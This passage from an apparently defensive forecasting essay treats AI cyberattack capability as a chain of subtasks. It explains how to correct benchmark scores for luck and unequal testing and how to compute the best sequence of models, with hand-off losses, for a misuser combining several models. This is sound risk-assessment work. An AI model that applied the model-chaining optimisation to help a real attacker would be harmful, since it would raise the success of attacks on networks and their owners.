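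### Correcting for luck

The simplest remedy is to choose the leaders on one set of tasks and score them on another. With 40 tasks per subtask, a forecaster can use 20 to pick the leader and record only its score on the other 20. Luck in the first half can't carry over to the second, so the five equal models would average 50% and the chain 12.5%. The forecaster can then swap the halves and average the two results.

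This makes the estimate less precise. A score on 20 tasks has a standard error of 11 points, and the product of three such scores would typically miss the true 12.5% by about five points. The only real solution is to use more tasks. Xu and colleagues give a rule for the number required, which grows with the square of the accuracy wanted. In the example with five equal and independent models, it would take about 850 tasks to keep luck from inflating the top score by two points or more on average. Few benchmarks for stages of an attack are close to that size.

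Shrinkage uses all the tasks at once. The forecaster moves each score towards a common mean, by more when the scores are noisier:

corrected score = mean + w × (score − mean)

Here w is the share of the variance between scores that reflects real differences between models. Suppose five models average 50% and their scores have a standard deviation of 11.2 points. Their variance is then 125, and sampling error from using 40 tasks accounts for 62.5 of that, so w is 0.5. The best model would typically score 63%, and shrinkage lowers that to 56.5%.

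With only five models, the estimate of w is rough. The choice of mean also matters, because shrinking a flagship's score towards an average that includes small, cheap models would make the flagship look worse than it is. It is better to shrink each score towards what the model's general ability predicts for that subtask. The corrected composite will then be close to the best single model if the general factor explains nearly all the variation in scores, but a model with real strengths that show up across many tasks will keep most of its lead.

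How much to correct also depends on what the forecaster wants to know. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares the winner's estimated value with two different things, the true value of the best option and the winner's own true value. In the shrinkage example, the best of the five models truly succeeds about 59% of the time on average, but the model with the highest score averages only 56.5%, because it is sometimes not the best one. A misuser choosing from the same benchmark results would get 56.5%, and someone who already knew the best model would get about 59%, so the uncorrected 63% is too high in either case.

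Xu and colleagues tested their correction by splitting 14 benchmarks in half 200 times, ranking models on one half and comparing the leader's score with its result on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers another method, which gives a valid margin of error for a selected winner even when the candidates' results depend on each other.

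Splitting a benchmark doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a constructed case where an option chosen with a flawed statistical model looks excellent but achieves nothing, even though the analyst split the sample. The same could happen with a threat chain. If a developer's training data included tasks like those in the benchmark, its model would do well on both halves but fall short of those scores in a real network.

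### Unequal tests

Published scores depend partly on how hard the testers tried, which can matter more than luck. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than benchmarks usually allow. Raising the limit on Humanity's Last Exam from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points on average. On FrontierMath, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points, although that test used only 12 problems. On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large limit added only 0.3 points.

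Two identical models could therefore differ by 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam because one was tested more generously, which is more than the nine points that the best of five gains by luck. Taking the highest published score on each subtask tends to select whichever model was tested most generously, so the composite may reflect differences in testing methods more than the models' different strengths. On BountyBench, for example, the split between the leading models disappeared when all the models ran in the same program.

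Equal budgets don't fully solve this, because models differ in how much they gain from extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gained more from large budgets. All ten models they compared on 71 short cyber tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so a higher limit might have changed their ranking. They recommend reporting performance over a range of budgets. For a composite, that would give separate estimates for a misuser with little money and a rich organisation.

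The number of answers a model may submit also affects its score. In their main results, McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solved if any of a model's submissions is correct. When they counted only the first or the last submission from models that got no feedback, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. A model in a threat chain has to pass on one result, so its score with many attempts is too high for estimating a crossing date unless something in the task reveals which attempt worked.

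### Subtasks that succeed or fail together

Multiplying scores along the chain also assumes that the subtasks are independent, and the error can be large when they aren't. Suppose half of all targets are badly defended, and a model succeeds at each of three subtasks 80% of the time against those targets and 20% of the time against the rest. Its average on every subtask is 50%, so multiplying gives a 12.5% chance of completing the chain. The true chance is 26%, because most of its successes come from the same badly defended targets.

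This makes the simple product too low for both a single model and the composite, but it usually affects the single model more. In the earlier three-model example, the strongest possible positive correlation would raise Model A's chance of completing the chain from 18% to 40%, and the composite's from 57.6% to 80%. The composite would then be twice as likely as Model A to complete the chain, down from 3.2 times as likely.

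Whether the composite benefits from the correlation also depends on what causes it. A weak target is easier for every model, so the composite benefits too. But a model may also do well at several stages in one run because it understood the target early. Some of that understanding can be lost when another model takes over, so the composite may not get this benefit.

The best check is to run single models through the whole chain. If the product of Model A's subtask scores is 18% but the model finishes 12% of runs, its success rate is a third lower than the product implies. Reducing the composite estimate by a third as well gives 38% instead of 57.6%. This adjustment is crude, since the composite may fail for different reasons, but it is better than assuming that the product is exact.

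### The best sequence when switching costs something

The composite estimate should also account for hand-offs between models. Let h be the share of the success rate that remains after each hand-off. If h is 90%, the two hand-offs in the three-model example lower the composite's success rate from 57.6% to 46.7% (0.576 × 0.9 × 0.9), which is below the 50% threshold.

When hand-offs between models carry a penalty, keeping a slightly weaker model for two subtasks in a row can be better than using the best model for each. With five models and nine subtasks there are nearly two million possible sequences, but a short recursive calculation finds the best one without trying them all.

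Let p(m, s) be model m's success rate on subtask s, and let V(m, s) be the best chance of completing everything up to subtask s with model m doing that subtask. For the first subtask, V is just the model's success rate. After that:

V(m, s) = p(m, s) × the larger of [ V(m, s − 1) ] and [ h × the highest V(k, s − 1) among the other models k ]

The first bracket is the chance of getting that far if model m also did the previous subtask. The second is the chance if another model did it and handed over its work. The forecaster calculates V for each model at each subtask in turn. The highest value at the last subtask is the friction-adjusted composite, and the forecaster can recover the sequence by recording each choice.

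Here are the results for the three models when h is 60%:

| Model doing the latest subtask | After subtask 1 | After subtask 2 | After subtask 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 36.0% (A, A) | 18.0% (A, A, A) |
| Model B | 50% | 43.2% (A, B) | 17.3% (A, B, B) |
| Model C | 40% | 27.0% (A, C) | 21.6% (A, C, C) |

The best sequence is A, C, C, which completes the chain 21.6% of the time. Model B is much better than C at the second subtask, but using it there would add a hand-off and lower the completion rate to 20.7%. After two subtasks, the sequence A, B is well ahead of A, C, so a forecaster who kept only the leading sequence at each stage would have missed the best one.

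The number of models worth using depends on h:

| Hand-off success | Best sequence | Chance of completing the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | A, B, C | 57.6% |
| 90% | A, B, C | 46.7% |
| 80% | A, B, C | 36.9% |
| 60% | A, C, C | 21.6% |
| 40% | A, A, A | 18.0% |

Using all three models is best when h is above 62.5%, and Model A alone is best when h is below 50%. If h is at most 100%, the friction-adjusted figure lies between the best single model's calculated chance and the composite's. h can also differ for each pair of models and each stage, and it can exceed 100%, which would fit the tests in which a weaker model did better by taking over a stronger one's work.

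Nobody has measured h for most stages of an attack. The losses of 13% and 19% in the programming tests came from models that took over unfinished work. Until better measurements exist, a forecaster should show results for several values of h. The calculation should also use scores corrected for luck, because searching for the best sequence also selects for lucky results.

### SaferAI's risk models

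In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published a useful example of a forecast built from a threat chain. Their models cover nine scenarios, from an amateur's phishing scam to espionage by a leading state. Each scenario includes a MITRE ATT&CK tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. The expected annual damage depends on the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm from each success.

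Experts estimated how each of these quantities would change once an AI could complete tasks of a given difficulty on either Cybench or BountyBench. The "state of the art" AI in these risk models combines OpenAI's Codex on BountyBench with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Cybench, with no allowance for hand-offs. This composite also mixes testing methods, because Codex had up to three attempts at each BountyBench task, while the researchers intended the Cybench value to represent success on the first try.

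Even so, the mixture isn't a full composite, because with only two benchmarks, at most two AI models can contribute. The researchers found no suitable benchmark for social engineering, so they used scores on technical tasks to estimate its success. If one AI model were much better than the others at persuading people, these risk models would not reflect that advantage.

The method also smooths out each model's unevenness. The researchers ranked the BountyBench tasks by difficulty, from 1 (easiest) to 47, and Codex had solved those ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113. The researchers then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks total no more than 113. Ranks 1 to 14 total 105, and adding 15 would exceed the limit, so the method treats Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. Codex had solved only two of those, along with three much harder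 ones.

The experts then assumed that an AI able to do the task ranked 14th could do every easier task. This assumption builds an extreme form of the one-ability view into the forecast before any scores go in. Two agents that had solved completely different tasks could end up at the same point on the scale. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that models may not pass tasks in the assumed order and that their method is an approximation.

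The scale is also too coarse to date a crossing, because the researchers collected estimates for only ten of the 47 tasks. The middle two of those ten rank 16th and 31st, so an agent's total could rise from 136 to 495 without changing the estimated risk. A forecast based on this scale would stay flat through several releases and then jump.

The estimates are very uncertain. Nine cybersecurity experts covered one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five kinds of expert, and one human expert checked the answers. Both groups covered the ransomware scenario, and there the human experts expected AI to increase the damage by far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. A disagreement of that size could easily obscure any gap between a composite and a single model. Murray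 and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Little outside evidence exists to settle such disagreements. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that data on harm clearly caused by AI are scarce, which makes these risk models hard to check. Their structure is still worth keeping, because a forecaster could attach a named AI model's score to each tactic, then calculate the chance of success for the best single model, for the composite and for the composite with hand-off losses. The software already allows for attackers who use several AI models with different capabilities, although the published results don't use this feature.

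### Reporting three dates

A forecast should give three crossing dates: one for the best single model, one for the composite without friction, and one for the composite after hand-off losses. The calculation could go as follows:

1. Fix the threat chain, the hazard threshold and the set of models that the assumed attacker can use, before looking at any scores.
2. Test all the models with the same tools and token budgets, starting each subtask from the same prepared position.
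3. Choose the leaders and the best sequence on half the tasks, score them on the other half, then swap the halves.
4. For each past date, calculate the three chances of completing the chain, and check the single-model figure against end-to-end tests.
5. Fit a trend to each of the three series and find when it reaches the threshold.
6. Repeat the last three steps on random samples of the tasks, to get a range for each date and for the gaps between them.

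To illustrate how the results might look in the three-model example, suppose the scores date from today, success rates double every six months, and each hand-off multiplies the success rate by 0.9. Suppose also that a held-out test lowers each subtask's leading score by five percentage points, from 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 to 0.85, 0.75 and 0.75.

| Forecast | Before correction | Crosses 50% | After correction | Crosses 50% |
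|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 18.0% | In 8.8 months | 17.0% | In 9.3 months |
| Composite without friction | 57.6% | 1.2 months ago | 47.8% | In 0.4 months |
| Composite with hand-off losses | 46.7% | In 0.6 months | 38.7% | In 2.2 months |

In this example, correcting for luck and allowing for hand-offs shortens the composite's lead from ten months to about seven. With nine subtasks, eight hand-offs that each succeed 90% of the time would cut the composite's chance of success by more than half. A forecaster would then have to run the recursion to see whether fewer switches did better.

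The dates also depend on how the forecaster extends the trend. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but don't measure how far apart they are. Going from 50% to 60% may be a bigger or smaller improvement than going from 80% to 90%. Suppose a single model's success rate rose from 40% to 50% to 60% at six-month intervals. If it keeps rising in a straight line, it reaches 90% in another 18 months. If progress is steady in log-odds instead, it takes more than 26 months.

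The composite's forecast lead over the single model can vary much less between methods than either crossing date does. If a composite is at 70% now and improves at the same pace, it reaches 90% in 12 months by the first method and 20 by the second. Its lead is six months by the first method and six and a half by the second. A forecaster who isn't sure about the scale should therefore trust the lead more than the dates, provided that both series improve in the same way.

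### A test on past data

AISI's records of its 32-step simulated attack could show whether a composite would have given useful early warning. McFadyen and colleagues describe five runs by each of five models released between September 2025 and April 2026. No single model finished the attack until April. Someone could set aside the April results, build a composite from the four earlier models and calculate whether it should already have been able to finish.

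For each step, the analyst would count how many of a model's runs reached it and how many of those passed it. Each passing rate is conditional on reaching the step, so multiplying the rates along the chain doesn't require the steps to be independent. The analyst would then calculate what the three forecasts would have been at each model's release. The composite would count as useful if it predicted completion clearly before April and the forecast from single models didn't.

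The existing records probably can't settle the question alone, because they contain no data on steps that a model never reached. Even a step that a model failed in all five attempts could have a true success rate as high as 45%. With so few runs, luck would also greatly inflate the composite. If five models each had a 50% chance of passing a stage and each attempted it five times, the highest observed pass rate would average about 75%. The composite's calculated chance of passing nine such stages would then be almost 40 times too high.

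AISI also points out that when a model stalls, we can't tell whether it lacked the skill for that step or had lost its way in a long task. Three of the five models were still making progress when they ran out of tokens, so some may only have needed a larger budget. Dates need care as well, because AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 times in 10, up from 3 in 10 for the first version. Chance alone would produce a gain at least that large nearly one time in five, although the later version also solved a second simulation.

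New runs with the old models would be much more informative. AISI could save the network's state at several points in the attack and run every model many times from each one. This would fill in the missing steps and show whether different models really led at different stages. Evaluators could then run the best sequence of models from start to finish, with each model continuing the previous one's actual work, and compare the result with the friction-adjusted forecast.

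The comparison needs a control in which a fresh copy of the same model takes over at each hand-off. If that copy does as well as a different developer's model, the gain comes from starting again with a clear record, and the composite has no advantage. The result would still come from one simulated network without human defenders. AISI could repeat the test on its second simulation, Cooling Tower, with the models that were available before Mythos Preview solved it.
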